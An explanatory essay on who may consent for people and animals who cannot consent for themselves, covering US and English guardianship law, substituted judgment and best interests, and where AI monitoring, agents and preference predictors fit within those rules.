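# Who may consent for children, animals, incapacitated people and future generations when AI systems act for them

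## What consent does and why some parties cannot give it

Consent is a person's agreement to let others do something they would otherwise have no right to do. Doctors need it before they operate, researchers before they enrol a volunteer, and a neighbour before he borrows a car. But adults with advanced dementia, small children, animals and people who will be born decades later can neither agree to nor refuse the decisions that affect them. Somebody else has to decide for them, usually a parent, a guardian, a named agent or a court. Whoever is entitled to decide is the surrogate, and the person, animal or future person they decide for is the represented party.

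AI is already used to monitor people in vulnerable circumstances through wearable devices and home sensors, according to *Artificial intelligence in health and social care* from the Care Quality Commission (CQC), which regulates those services in England. Bioethicists have also proposed preference predictors, software that would estimate which treatment an incapacitated patient would have chosen. Whether anyone may use such systems on people who cannot consent to them depends first on what consent does.

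### What a valid "yes" changes

A surgeon who removes a man's appendix with his agreement has treated him, but the same operation on a man who refused it is an assault, even if it goes perfectly. Consent makes this difference because people owe one another duties not to cut, touch or confine, and the person owed such a duty can usually cancel it. *Understanding, Communication, and Consent*, a philosophical paper on what the parties to consent must understand, defines valid consent as consent that successfully waives a right. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent*, the philosopher Nir Eyal notes that doctors may not perform a substantial intervention on a capable adult without her valid consent, even when they recommend it and it would help her, unless there is grave danger to others.

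Consent does not end a duty of care or supply a reason to act, though. If a patient agrees to either of two operations and the surgeon believes that one is much better for her, the surgeon would still wrong her by choosing the worse one. And a care home with a signed consent form for a bedroom camera still needs a good reason to switch it on.

A surrogate who consents gives up someone else's right. When a father agrees to his daughter's operation, for example, he releases the surgeon from a duty owed to her. Most people accept that he may do this, but the usual justification for consent, that people may give up their own rights, does not apply. Any arrangement for consenting on behalf of children, incapacitated adults, animals or future people therefore needs a different justification.

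### Capacity, information and voluntariness

Consent is valid only if the person has capacity, has adequate information and agrees voluntarily.

Capacity is the ability to understand, weigh and communicate a particular decision. It is assessed for each decision rather than for the person as a whole. The test in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision-Making Capacity* is whether the individual can accomplish the task at hand. A woman with dementia may be able to choose her clothes and visitors but unable to decide whether to sell her house. Incapacity is common. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* (Funer and Hempeler, 2026) cites studies in which roughly a quarter to a third of adults in hospital lacked capacity when key medical decisions had to be made. Among psychiatric inpatients, the average was around 40 to 45%.

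Information covers both what others tell a person and what the person understands, and these can differ. Participants in drug trials often receive a full explanation and still believe that the trial exists for their own medical benefit. People also disagree about how much to disclose. The law has used three standards: what professionals customarily disclose, what a reasonable patient would find relevant, and what the particular patient, whose values may be unusual, would find relevant. A surrogate complicates all three standards because the surrogate hears about risks that someone else will bear.

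Consent must be voluntary, which rules out coercion, roughly a threat to make someone seriously worse off unless she agrees. Medical ethics often applies a stricter standard. If a doctor invites his own patient into a study and she fears that her care will suffer if she declines, many would doubt her consent even though the doctor threatened nothing. The same worry applies to care home residents, who depend on staff for meals and washing. Under CQC guidance on recording equipment, providers should make clear that nobody will lose out by refusing.

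When someone lacks the capacity to consent, the requirement passes to a substitute, such as an earlier written instruction or a surrogate. What the substitute must achieve depends on why consent is required, and philosophers disagree about that. One view is that consent protects people, because they usually know their own good best. If that were the only reason, a well-informed surrogate or accurate software would do just as well. Eyal imagines patients who refuse treatments that a reliable algorithm predicts they would be glad to have had. Yet most people think a capable Jehovah's Witness may refuse a blood transfusion whatever anyone predicts. A second view is that consent serves autonomy, a person's governance of her own life, so a substitute must derive from her own will. A third view appeals to non-domination, the idea that nobody should live under another's arbitrary control, which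 would make supervising the surrogate especially important.

Eyal finds counterexamples to each account. For instance, closely supervised doctors still need consent, which is hard to explain as protection against domination. The consent requirement probably rests on several grounds. If so, any surrogate can protect the represented party and submit to checks, but cannot supply an authorisation that the party never gave.

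### Assent, dissent, authorisation and representation

A child who nods when a nurse explains an injection is giving assent, a sign of willingness from someone who cannot give valid consent. The US research regulations, in eCFR's *§ 46.402 Definitions*, require the child's affirmative agreement; failing to object does not count. The philosopher Jane Johnson (2023), in *A New Strategy for Animal Research*, adds that assent needs some advance understanding of what will happen, though nobody has settled how much. She calls cooperation without that understanding acquiescence. Researchers at Emory University scanned dogs that lay unrestrained in the machine and could walk out at any time. They described the dogs' staying as assent, but by Johnson's definitions it was closer to acquiescence.

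Dissent is a sign of unwillingness, in words or behaviour, from someone who cannot give a valid refusal. It requires much less understanding than assent does, since a rat that struggles or a toddler who screams can object to a procedure without understanding it. Observers can misread the sign, because the animal may be hungry or dislike the person holding it. A decision-maker may also have grounds to override dissent. Johnson gives the example of a parent who enrols an objecting child in research because it offers a treatment unavailable elsewhere.

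Refusal can therefore count even when the same party's consent would not, because refusal leaves the party's protection in place. Consent, understood as release from a duty, removes that protection, so it matters whether the person consenting understands what she is giving up.

Authorisation by a third party is the surrogate's own decision to allow something to happen to the represented party. The US regulations therefore call a parent's or guardian's agreement "permission" rather than "consent". Representation is weaker than authorisation. A member of parliament who argues for people who will be born in 2100 speaks for their interests, but others make the decision. Her speaking for them does not release anyone from a duty towards them, and parliament may vote against her.

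In June 2026, the UK Supreme Court moved one of these boundaries in *A Reference by the Attorney General for Northern Ireland*. The case concerned when a care arrangement for an adult who lacks capacity counts as a deprivation of liberty under article 5 of the European Convention on Human Rights. There is no such deprivation if the person validly consents to the confinement. The court held that someone who lacks legal capacity to decide where to live can still give that consent if she is conscious of her surroundings, has a basic understanding of her living circumstances and shows that she accepts them. In the terms used above, this is something like assent with one of the legal effects of consent.

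The effect is narrow. According to the passages in Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Supreme Court overrules Cheshire West* (2026), the judges distinguished this consent from the waiver of a right and ruled out inferring it where there is serious doubt. Six days later, CQC (2026) told care providers that the definition does not apply to consent to care and treatment. Local Government Lawyer's *Supreme Court overrules Cheshire West judgment on deprivations of liberty* reported that three charities that had intervened nonetheless called the ruling "the biggest rollback of disability rights in a generation". There is at least one good reason for unease, which is that consistently overriding dissent may suppress it. Johnson warns that animals treated this way may fall into learned helplessness. An animal that has given up objecting can look much like a contented one, and nothing suggests that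 humans are different.

### Four kinds of party, and what each leaves behind

The people and animals who cannot consent differ in how much evidence of their will a surrogate has to work with.

Adults who once had capacity and lost it leave the most guidance about what they would want. There may be an advance directive (a written instruction about future care), a named agent, remembered conversations, decades of choices and many emails. Funer and Hempeler, following the philosophers Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock, distinguish an advance directive, which is an act by which the person decided something ahead of time, from evidence of what she might have decided. An email in which she pitied a neighbour on a ventilator is only evidence, and so is a prediction from ten thousand such emails, however accurate. Many people leave no directive, or a vague one. Some, such as patients with delirium, will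 recover, and a decision that can wait until then probably should.

Children have never been competent to consent, so they have no earlier competent wishes to consult. They do assent and dissent, with growing understanding, and they will later judge what their parents allowed. Chwang argues in *A Defense of Subsequent Consent* that consent given after an act can make the same kind of moral difference as consent given before it. The usual objection is that consent works by permitting an act, and nobody can permit what has already happened. A child's later approval is also weaker as evidence, because the upbringing being judged helped form the values the child uses to judge it.

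Animals, and some people with lifelong severe impairments, have preferences but will never have the capacity to consent to most of what others do to them. The only evidence of their preferences is their present behaviour, which takes skill to interpret. Under stress, prey species may freeze where predators become aggressive, so a rabbit that keeps still may not be calm. The Supreme Court noted that some disabled adults speak, some use Makaton (a system of signs and symbols), some rely on sounds or gestures, and some understand the options for their care but cannot weigh them. Surrogates have little basis here for substituted judgment, which means choosing what the party would have chosen, so they usually rely on best interests, meaning what is best for the party overall.

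People who do not yet exist have no behaviour from which to infer their wishes, and their verdict will come too late to guide the decision. Philosophers sometimes appeal to hypothetical consent, the agreement someone would have given under stated conditions but never gave. *Hypothetical Consent* (Enoch 2017) discusses treating an unconscious patient who would surely have agreed if awake. Others can guess what that patient would want from his character and history. Someone born in 2100 has neither yet, so claims on her behalf rest on general assumptions about what people need. However, much of what will affect her is public policy, such as Eyal's example of traffic rules that change accident rates, and governments do not seek individual consent for that from living people either. Living adults can still vote and complain, so the main thing future people lack in such cases is a voice in the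 decision, rather than a personal veto.

### Three roles for an AI system

An AI system may make decisions that affect a represented party, carry out a human surrogate's decisions, or act as the surrogate itself, in which case it is an AI proxy. A hypothetical case can illustrate all three roles. Joan is 84, has moderate dementia and lives in an English care home, where software is involved in her monitoring, finances and treatment.

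A pressure sensor lies under Joan's mattress, and a radar unit on the wall follows her movements. *Ethics of Sensor-Based Surveillance of People with Dementia in Clinical Practice* (2025) describes such devices as gradually entering hospitals and nursing homes, where nurses are scarce. When Joan sits up at two in the morning, the AI system classifies the movement as harmless or as the start of a fall, and whether a carer comes into her room depends on the result. The system makes such decisions many times a night. Somebody approved its installation, but no surrogate has approved any of these decisions. CQC guidance asks for a documented best-interests decision where a resident lacks the capacity to consent to surveillance. That decision should also cover the type of sensor, since some are more intrusive than others. *The technological frontier in fall management for older adults with dementia*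 (2026) finds that video and audio give the richest information and are also among the most intrusive. That single approval has to cover everything the system does afterwards, while Joan's condition and perhaps the software change.

Joan may object without saying so. The review *Enhancing Enrollment and Adherence in Long-Term Wearable Research on Dementia* (2025) quotes a warning that people who forget why they agreed to monitoring can become agitated and disable or destroy the equipment. Monitoring software might well log a torn-off wristband as a fault, whereas a carer who found it on the floor could wonder whether Joan was refusing to be monitored. *Artificial intelligence in dementia care* (2026) says that safety monitoring can become intrusive surveillance, especially when a person cannot fully consent or meaningfully withdraw.

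Joan's son Peter manages her money under a power of attorney, a document she signed while she still could, naming him to act for her. He instructs an AI agent to pay the home's fees each month, keep £2,000 in reserve and stop any unused subscriptions. Because the agent carries out a surrogate's decisions, it needs no entitlement of its own, just as a standing order at the bank needs none. This holds only as far as Peter's instructions settle the matter. Suppose the agent cancels a magazine that Joan no longer reads but likes to have on her table. Peter chose the rule, but the agent determined what counted as unused, and to that extent it made a decision about her.

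Then Joan, who left no directive, develops pneumonia, and her doctors need to know whether she would have wanted intensive treatment. A preference predictor could be used here in several ways, though *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?* (Refolo, Sacchini and colleagues, 2025) found no functional prototype for clinical practice as of March 2025. Funer and Hempeler recount three uses that the bioethicists Annette Rid and David Wendler envisaged in 2014. The prediction could inform the discussion between Peter and the doctors, serve as a weak default that stands unless Peter objects, or serve as a strong default that stands unless there is compelling reason to think it contradicts Joan's values. A later proposal would go further and make the AI a proxy. Where no legally authorised surrogate exists, an "autonomy algorithm" would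 have the authority to decide, ahead of family members.

A useful practical test is whether a human with the authority to say no had a real chance to do so. By that test, if nobody can reach Peter one night, a strong default comes close to an AI proxy. Health professionals in the focus groups of *Barriers and facilitators to healthcare artificial intelligence adoption in Wales* (2026) thought that AI needs no separate consent where it only helps a clinician who then decides. This is reasonable for a prediction that doctors discuss and may discard, but much less so for one that takes effect by default. The evidence for fully transferring authority to AI is thin. *Artificial Intelligence and Large Language Models in Surgical Shared Decision-Making*, a review from October 2026, concludes that current data do not support autonomous consent or AI-directed treatment choices.

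Sim, Quek and colleagues (2025) tried something close to the proxy role in *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling*. In four workshops, they asked 15 participants to train an AI agent as their personal proxy for advance care planning, which means deciding ahead of time what care one would want. They report 86.7% agreement with the agent. However, the sample was small, and the participants could still say whether the agent had understood them, while Joan's proxy would have to work without that correction.

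## How the law decides who may act for an adult without capacity

Peter's power of attorney covers Joan's money but not the treatment of her pneumonia. Authority over her treatment goes first to anyone she appointed for that purpose while she still had capacity. If she appointed nobody, many US states use a fixed list of relatives. Failing that, a court can appoint someone. Michigan, under its Estates and Protected Individuals Code, and England and Wales, under the Mental Capacity Act 2005, allow both kinds of appointment. Neither has a general list of relatives, and they deal with that gap very differently.

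### An agent the person chose

In England, Joan could have signed a lasting power of attorney for health and welfare, which is separate from the one for money. The Office of the Public Guardian, which supervises people who act for others, would have had to register it before anyone could use it. Her attorney could then have made only the decisions she could no longer make, and could have refused life-sustaining treatment only if the document expressly allowed it.

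In Michigan, an adult can name someone to make treatment decisions for her by signing a patient advocate designation in front of two witnesses. It takes effect once her doctor and a second physician or psychologist find that she can no longer take part in those decisions. The advocate can refuse treatment that is keeping her alive only if she has clearly given him permission to do so.

An agent whom a person appointed while she had capacity has a stronger claim than any other surrogate because she chose him. She never agreed to the particular operation he later approves, but she agreed that he should decide. The law therefore gives him priority. A Michigan judge may not give a guardian powers that a patient advocate already holds. In England, a deputy (roughly the equivalent of an American guardian) may not contradict an attorney who is acting within his authority. However, people who never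 had the capacity to sign cannot appoint an agent, and many who could have signed never did.

### Relatives whom nobody appointed

The Uniform Health-Care Decisions Act of 1993, a model statute for US states to adopt, contains a typical list of default surrogates. The patient's spouse comes first, unless they are legally separated, followed by an adult child, a parent and an adult sibling. If none of them is available, another adult who has shown special concern for the patient and knows her values can act. When several children disagree, the doctors follow the majority. If the children split evenly, they and everyone below them on the list lose their authority.

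Ranking people by kinship is a way of guessing who knows the patient and cares about her. It is quick and easy, and the guess is probably right for most families. But a husband who moved out years ago without a formal separation outranks the sister who visits every day.

In Michigan, a relative usually needs either a signed designation or a court order to make medical decisions for an adult without capacity. Researchers therefore advise adults to name a decision-maker in advance, especially in states without automatic surrogate laws, according to *Court-appointed medical guardian study reveals role in care of highly vulnerable*, a November 2026 news release from the University of Michigan Institute for Healthcare Policy & Innovation.

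English law gives next of kin no power to decide either, but families rarely have to go to court. Section 5 of the Mental Capacity Act protects people who provide care or treatment from liability if they reasonably believe that the person lacks capacity and that the care or treatment is in her best interests. Joan's doctors would therefore decide on treatment for her pneumonia. Section 4 requires them to consult Peter about her wishes and values where that is practicable and appropriate, but he cannot consent or refuse on her behalf. The Court of Protection, which hears cases under the Act, can decide if he and the doctors cannot agree about something serious. If an English hospital followed a preference predictor's output unless Peter objected, he would have a veto that he does not have now.

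### How a court appoints a guardian

US courts oversee about 1.3 million adult guardianships, according to the best estimate in a report from the federal Office of Justice Programs. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Guardianship Overview* lists the usual grounds for guardianship as that the person cannot make critical decisions on her own, has no alternative such as a power of attorney, and would be at risk of substantial harm to herself or her property if the court did nothing. A diagnosis of dementia is not enough by itself.

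In Michigan, the process starts when somebody with an interest in the person's welfare, such as a relative or a hospital, files a petition. The petition must describe her condition and give recent examples of conduct that show why she needs a guardian. Unless she has her own lawyer, the court then appoints a guardian ad litem, who visits her, explains the proceedings and reports to the judge, but makes no decisions about her life.

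The judge can order a doctor or mental health professional to examine the adult, and she can obtain an independent evaluation. She has the right to attend the hearing, question witnesses and ask for a jury. The judge may appoint a guardian only if there is clear and convincing evidence that she is incapacitated and needs a guardian for her continuing care. This standard is stricter than the usual one in civil cases. In an emergency, the judge can appoint a temporary guardian first and hold the full hearing within 28 days.

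A judge who decides to appoint someone must also decide how much power to give them. A full guardian can make virtually all of the person's decisions, while a limited guardian has only the powers named in the order. Michigan judges are supposed to grant no more power than the person's condition requires. English law limits appointments further. Under section 16 of the Mental Capacity Act, the Court of Protection should prefer to make a single decision itself rather than appoint a deputy. When it does appoint one, it must keep the deputy's powers as narrow and brief as reasonably practicable. However, the English court needs to find incapacity only on the balance of probabilities.

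Supervision continues after the appointment. A Michigan guardian must report on the person's condition at least once a year, and the court reviews the case after the first year and then every three years. *Guardianship Abuse*, a page by May Oberfell Lorber, a law firm that works in the state, describes how an outside investigator visits the adult's home and speaks to her and the guardian separately. She can ask the judge, even in an informal letter, to remove the guardian or end the guardianship. She has to know about that right to use it, and Boyer and Morgan, in *MAXIMIZING AUTONOMY AND ENSURING ACCOUNTABILITY*, point to a uniform guardianship act under which the court must send the adult a statement of her rights in plain language and 16-point type.

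Practice often falls short of these rules. Michigan residents told officials that courts had held hearings without proper notice or a chance to speak, and had passed over family members, according to the state's *Guardian Legislation Frequently Asked Questions*. *Patterns of Court Monitoring of Guardianship Practice in Iowa* (Swenson, 2020) sampled open guardianship cases from all 99 of the state's counties, about 28% of which had been open for more than ten years. In more than half of the sampled cases, the guardian had at some point been late in filing required documents about the person's medical condition, and in a third, this had happened within the past two years. Late filing does not prove that anyone was harmed, but it makes harm harder for a court to notice.

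In a set of short essays for Bloomberg Law, the legal scholars Cahn, Diller and Smith disagree about the main fault in guardianship. Smith blames probate courts, some of which have part-time judges and keep no record of proceedings. Diller thinks that courts impose guardianship far too readily, often because of a housing or health crisis that had another solution. Cahn defends guardianship itself and blames bad guardians and weak oversight, adding that successful guardianships get no publicity. There is too little data to settle the matter. Nobody knows how common abuse by guardians is, or how many people under guardianship could have managed without it.

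### What guardians owe and what they may not decide

A guardian has a fiduciary duty, a legal duty to act loyally and carefully for another person and to account for what he does. He must not profit from his position beyond any approved fee, and he must keep records and keep the person's money separate from his own. Michigan guardians must also consult the person before any major decision whenever meaningful communication is possible. A guardian who abuses his authority may face removal, other sanctions or prosecution. The law separately regulates whether he should decide according to the person's best interests or what the person would have chosen.

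The law bars almost all surrogates from making certain decisions. Section 27 of the Mental Capacity Act prohibits consenting to marriage, civil partnership or sexual relations on someone else's behalf, and section 29 prohibits voting on their behalf. Under section 20, deputies also may not refuse life-sustaining treatment, make the person's will or forbid a named individual to have contact with her.

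US law varies by state. Boyer and Morgan explain that adults under guardianship keep every right that a court or statute has not restricted, and some states list those rights. Florida's list includes the right to receive visitors. In most states a guardian may not start divorce proceedings for the adult, though a minority now allow it.

These exclusions apply even when a surrogate knows what the person would choose. A daughter may know exactly how her father would vote, since he has voted the same way for fifty years, but the law still does not let her cast his ballot. Voting and marrying have value partly because people do them themselves, so more accurate AI predictions would give no reason to open these decisions to a surrogate of any kind. Medical treatment is different because somebody has to decide, whether or not the patient can.

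### People with nobody to speak for them

In November 2026, Shannon Clare, Kahli Zietlow and colleagues published a study of hospital requests for court-appointed guardians, based on the records of patients over 60 whom staff at the University of Michigan's hospital had referred for guardianship between 2019 and 2024. Kornicki (2026) reports the main results in a post, *THE HOSPITAL PIPELINE*. A second post, *WHO GETS COMFORT* (Kornicki, 2026), gives the sample as 236 patients and says the court granted 91% of the petitions. Kornicki campaigns against guardianship, so the figures deserve more weight than the conclusions Kornicki draws from them.

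Patients had been in the hospital for a month on average when it filed a petition for guardianship. Two-thirds of the guardianships began as temporary and a quarter were permanent from the start. Of the 211 patients who lived long enough to get a guardian, just over half got someone they knew and the rest got a professional. Michigan does not require professional guardians to have a licence or a minimum level of education. Patients on Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people with low incomes, were much more likely to get a professional. Patients with no education beyond high school were more likely to get a full guardian rather than a limited one.

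Nearly all of the patients had come from their own homes, but only 20% returned there. Among those with professional guardians, 80% went somewhere else, such as a nursing home. If both figures are right, patients with a relative or friend as guardian went home about as rarely as those with professionals. Kornicki counts the 80% figure against the professionals, but the likelier explanation is that people who spend a month in hospital and cannot make their own decisions are often too ill to live at home.

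Patients whose guardian already knew them were much more likely, regardless of insurance, to receive palliative care, which manages pain and other symptoms of serious illness. Relatives may have asked for it because they understood what the patient would find unbearable. But patients with relatives nearby may also have had different illnesses, and a review of one hospital's records cannot rule that out.

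Some patients in the study had a willing relative, and the obstacle for them was largely legal. A list of default surrogates would probably have let many of those relatives make the medical decisions without going to court, although a guardian might still have been needed for money or housing. Such a list would not have helped the other patients, who had nobody suitable to decide for them.

Geriatricians call people in the second position, who lack capacity, an advance directive and a surrogate, "unrepresented". I.M. Matters' *Improving care for unrepresented older adults* (2025) cites an estimate that between 70,000 and 330,000 older adults in the United States are unrepresented. The wide range shows how little anyone has counted them.

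Waiting for a guardian can itself do harm. *Prolonged Hospitalization and Adverse Events in Veterans Awaiting Guardianship* (2025) followed 170 patients in US veterans' hospitals. While they waited, 45% experienced holds, restraints or similar events, and 28% had infections or falls. Only 122 eventually got a guardian. The study had no comparison group of patients who got a surrogate promptly, so some of this would have happened anyway. Even so, waiting can keep patients in hospital after they are ready to leave. North Carolina law allows an appointment soon after the ten-day minimum for serving notice, but *A Financial Case for a Medical-Legal Partnership* found that most cases take more than 30 days, largely because too few lawyers handle them.

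There are ways to fill the gap without relying on a stranger who has many other clients. The American Geriatrics Society's *Making Medical Treatment Decisions for Unrepresented Older Adults* (2024) recommends that a hospital committee gather all the available evidence about the patient, apply the best-interests standard and guard against its own biases. Some states pay for public guardians, either directly or through private organisations, according to a November 2025 report on the Massachusetts Legislature's website. In England, if a patient facing serious medical treatment has only paid carers to speak for her, section 37 of the Mental Capacity Act requires the health service to instruct an independent mental capacity advocate. The advocate finds out what he can about her wishes and can challenge the doctors, but they still make the decision. She therefore has someone to represent her without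 having to wait for a guardian.

### The argument for replacing guardians with support

Some disability-rights advocates think better guardians are the wrong goal. Article 12 of the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities recognises that disabled people have legal capacity "on an equal basis with others in all aspects of life". Legal capacity, which is separate from mental capacity, is the standing to hold rights and act on them, for example by signing a lease. Article 12 also requires states to provide whatever support people need to exercise their legal capacity.

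In General Comment No. 1 (2014), the UN committee that monitors the convention concluded that a lack of mental capacity can never justify taking away legal capacity. It objected that states apply capacity tests mainly to disabled people, and that such tests presume to assess the inner workings of another person's mind. It called on states to replace substitute decision-making with supported decision-making, in which a person gets help to reach and express her own decision. For example, instead of a guardian signing a lease for a man with an intellectual disability, a friend he trusts would explain the lease and he would sign it himself.

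The committee has held to this view. The International Disability Alliance's *IDA's Compilation of CRPD Committee's Concluding Observations* (2025) shows that the committee told North Korea to "abolish guardianship regimes and all forms of substituted decision-making" and gave similar advice to Finland and Canada. The committee also urged the European Union to stop its members from joining a treaty under which countries recognise one another's guardianships. However, a general comment does not bind states. Canada ratified the convention with a reservation that preserves substitute decision-making in appropriate circumstances, and the United States has never ratified it.

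If someone cannot communicate a decision even with help, and serious efforts fail to establish what she wants, the committee said that others should act on the "best interpretation of will and preferences" rather than on her best interests. Suppose a woman with advanced dementia can no longer speak but pushes away one carer and relaxes with another. Her supporters should treat this as evidence of what she wants and arrange her care around it, even if the first carer is more efficient.

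Suppose an ambulance brings in an unconscious woman with no papers and no visitors, and surgeons must decide whether to amputate her leg. With no evidence of her wishes to interpret, they can ask only what most people would want, which is very close to asking what is best for her. Whoever answers that question is deciding for her, even if the law calls it support. That label could leave her worse off, because an acknowledged surrogate must report and can be removed by a judge, while an interpreter might face neither check.

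A defender of the General Comment can answer that such cases are rare and that most patients leave some evidence of their wishes, such as a neighbour's memory or a prayer book by the bed. The duty to search for that evidence is valuable, and this is a good reply to anyone who uses the unconscious stranger to justify full guardianship for a man who can say where he wants to live. But it does not show that a state could abolish every form of substitute decision-making. Support should therefore come first, and a surrogate should decide only what the person cannot decide with support. Cahn and colleagues report that US judges, lawyers and guardians at a national summit also wanted courts to ensure that people try support before any guardianship. English law already contains part of this idea. Under section 1 of the Mental Capacity Act, nobody may treat a person as unable to decide until all practicable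 steps to help her have failed.

An AI system that turns a lease into short sentences and pictures supports the man who then signs it, whereas one that picks the flat makes the decision for him. Article 12 also calls for safeguards against undue influence and conflicts of interest. An assistant built by a company that earns commission from landlords would therefore be a poor supporter, even if it explained the lease clearly.

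### What a surrogate may pass to an AI agent

Guardians and attorneys have always had help from other people. The State Bar of Michigan's *Probate Information* says guardians often need to hire accountants, lawyers or investment advisers. The probate court must approve the fees, and guardians must monitor the work. Presumably, they must monitor software that does the same jobs at least as closely.

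The Code of Practice under the Mental Capacity Act lets attorneys take expert advice and hand over tasks that the donor, the person who signed the power of attorney, would not have expected them to do personally. They usually cannot delegate decisions that depend on their discretion unless the donor authorised it. A similar rule applies to deputies, who need the court's authorisation instead. In Michigan, an agent under a financial power of attorney may delegate authority only if the document expressly allows it, and a patient advocate may do so only if the patient authorised it beforehand.

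Michigan guardians have more freedom and can use a power of attorney to delegate their powers over the person's care or property to another person for up to 180 days. But they must notify the court within seven days and give the delegate's name, address and telephone number. Even this rule is written for a delegate whom the judge can find and question, and a judge cannot do that with an AI agent.

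Execution should be treated differently from decision because a decision settles which of the represented party's interests should give way to another. When Peter decides to keep £2,000 in reserve, he weighs Joan's security against things she might enjoy now. Anyone can then check whether the agent kept the reserve by comparing the account with his instruction. If he tells the agent to "keep a sensible reserve", no one can check it this way, because the agent itself has to weigh security against enjoyment, which Joan chose Peter to do.

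Applied to common tasks, the rules point to roughly these answers:

| Task | Can an AI agent do it? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Pay a fixed monthly care fee | Yes | The surrogate has settled the payee and amount, and can check both |
| Reorder toiletries and clothes | Yes, within a budget and a list of what she likes | Small choices remain, but he can reverse them |
| Draft the annual report to the court | Yes, as a draft | The guardian must verify it and answers for its contents |
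| Shortlist care homes | Only as research | The surrogate never sees the homes that the agent leaves out |
| Sell investments when it judges the time right | Not without express authority to delegate | The choice of timing and risk is discretionary |
| Agree to a new sedative | No | The decision requires judgment about her, and often a conversation with her |

How much the instruction leaves open matters more than the kind of task. Capable agents are therefore riskier than simple ones in one respect. To pay the bills by standing order, Peter has to fill in the amounts. A good AI agent can act at once on "look after Mum's bills", so he may give it a good deal of discretion without noticing.

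It is also unclear who is liable for an AI agent's mistakes. Under the uniform act on which Michigan based its financial power-of-attorney law, an agent who takes care in choosing and monitoring another person is not liable for that person's errors. Software is not a person in that sense, so the protection probably does not apply, and a court would ask whether Peter himself had taken enough care. He would need spending limits, a log that he reads and a way to stop payments.

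A surrogate can also remain the formal decision-maker without making the decisions in practice. For example, a professional guardian with 60 clients might receive an AI recommendation for each and approve them all in an hour. She would have signed every decision but exercised little judgment about any of them. Professionals have the most to gain from such a system, and they often know the people they act for less well than other surrogates do.

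Michigan has a rule that would stop this for one decision. A guardian may sign a do-not-resuscitate order only if she has visited the person within the previous 14 days, discussed the order with them if meaningful communication is possible, and consulted the person's doctor directly. An AI agent could book the visit and summarise the medical notes, but the guardian would still have to go. Legislators could extend this requirement to other decisions that are hard to undo, such as selling someone's home or moving them out of it.

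## How a surrogate is supposed to decide

Under the law in most of the United States, a guardian deciding for a patient should first follow any instructions the patient recorded while she had capacity. If there are none, or none that fit the situation, the guardian should use substituted judgment, which means choosing what the patient would have chosen. If the guardian cannot work that out, she should choose what is in the patient's best interests.

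The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Advance Directives and Substitute Decision-Making* attributes this order to the priority medical ethics gives to autonomy. If a patient's right to refuse treatment survives her loss of capacity, others should keep deferring to her as far as they can, by following the decision she made or working out the one she would have made. The best-interests standard comes last because it rests on a different duty, the duty to do people good. In practice, applying it has usually meant asking what a reasonable person would want, such as comfort, freedom from pain and the recovery of lost abilities.

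### How American courts arrived at this order

In 1975, 21-year-old Karen Ann Quinlan stopped breathing and never regained awareness. Her father asked a court to make him her guardian so that he could have her respirator switched off. In 1976 the New Jersey Supreme Court held that she had a constitutional right to refuse the respirator and that this right would be worthless if it lapsed when she lost consciousness. Her guardian and family could therefore exercise it for her, using their best judgment about what she would have wanted. Her doctors first had to conclude that she had no reasonable chance of recovering awareness, and a hospital ethics committee had to agree. Quinlan could in fact breathe without the machine, and she lived until 1985.

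Friends testified that Quinlan had said she disliked the idea of being kept alive by such means. The court gave their evidence little weight because she had made the remarks casually and about other people. It relied instead on her family's judgment of what she would have wanted.

The highest court in Massachusetts also adopted substituted judgment, in *Saikewicz* (1977), but wanted a judge to decide rather than the family, the doctors and a committee. *Cruzan* (1990) was the first case of this kind to reach the US Supreme Court. Nancy Cruzan had been unconscious since a car crash in 1983, and her parents wanted doctors to remove her feeding tube. A former housemate recalled her saying that she would not want to live unless she could live at least halfway normally. Missouri's supreme court required clear and convincing evidence of her wishes and thought the housemate's account fell short.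 The US Supreme Court held, by five votes to four, that a state may set such a requirement and need not accept the family's view in place of the patient's. The majority reasoned that a mistaken decision to continue treatment can usually be corrected later, unlike a mistaken decision to stop it. Later that year, former colleagues came forward with more of Cruzan's remarks, a Missouri judge found the evidence sufficient, and she died in December.

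Quinlan's father and Cruzan's parents had similar evidence of what their daughters would have wanted. Quinlan's father won because New Jersey trusted a family to interpret thin evidence, while Cruzan's parents at first lost because Missouri did not. Substituted judgment therefore settles very little until someone also decides how much proof it requires and who bears the risk of error.

A written directive avoids much of this trouble. In 1990 Congress passed the Patient Self-Determination Act, which requires that patients be told they can write one. But Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2007), in *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*, point out that no directive, however detailed, gives clear instructions for every situation.

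### How English law combines the standards

Under the Mental Capacity Act, an adult's advance decision to refuse a treatment takes priority over everything else. If she made it while she had capacity, and it is valid and applies to the situation, doctors must follow it as though she were refusing now. A refusal of life-sustaining treatment must be in a signed and witnessed document that states it applies even if her life is at risk.

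Every other decision depends on best interests, which section 4 defines broadly. The decision-maker must consider the person's past and present wishes and feelings, especially anything she wrote while she had capacity. He must also consider the beliefs and values that would probably have influenced her, and anything else she would have taken into account. The UK Supreme Court said in *Aintree v James* (2013) that the purpose of the test is to consider matters from the patient's point of view.

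Much of the evidence that an American surrogate would use for substituted judgment therefore also goes into an English best-interests decision. Refolo and colleagues observe that a patient's preferences matter under either standard, since respecting them is usually part of what is good for her. When everyone knows what she would have chosen, an American surrogate should normally choose it. English doctors have to give that choice weight, often a great deal, but they may decide against it. They also cannot ignore how she feels today, because section 4 lists present feelings alongside past ones without ranking them.

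### Joan's remark in the car

Joan, the care home resident with moderate dementia, is 84. Suppose that at 70 she visited a friend who had the same illness. On the way home she told Peter that if she ever got like that, she would want no treatment for anything that might kill her. She no longer remembers the visit or the remark. She hums along to the radio, likes having her magazine on the table and is pleased when people come in. Now she has pneumonia, and a week of antibiotics would probably cure it.

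If Joan had put her refusal into a valid advance decision, her doctors would have to let the pneumonia take its course unless one of the Act's exceptions applied. An advance decision lapses if the person has done something clearly inconsistent with it. Only someone with capacity can withdraw one, but the Act does not require capacity for inconsistent conduct, so a lawyer could argue that Joan's evident enjoyment of life counts. A lawyer on the other side could reply that her enjoyment, such as humming along to the radio, does not express a view about antibiotics. Joan may well not have anticipated being happy, and the refusal also does not apply if there are reasonable grounds to believe that circumstances she did not anticipate have arisen and would have changed her mind.

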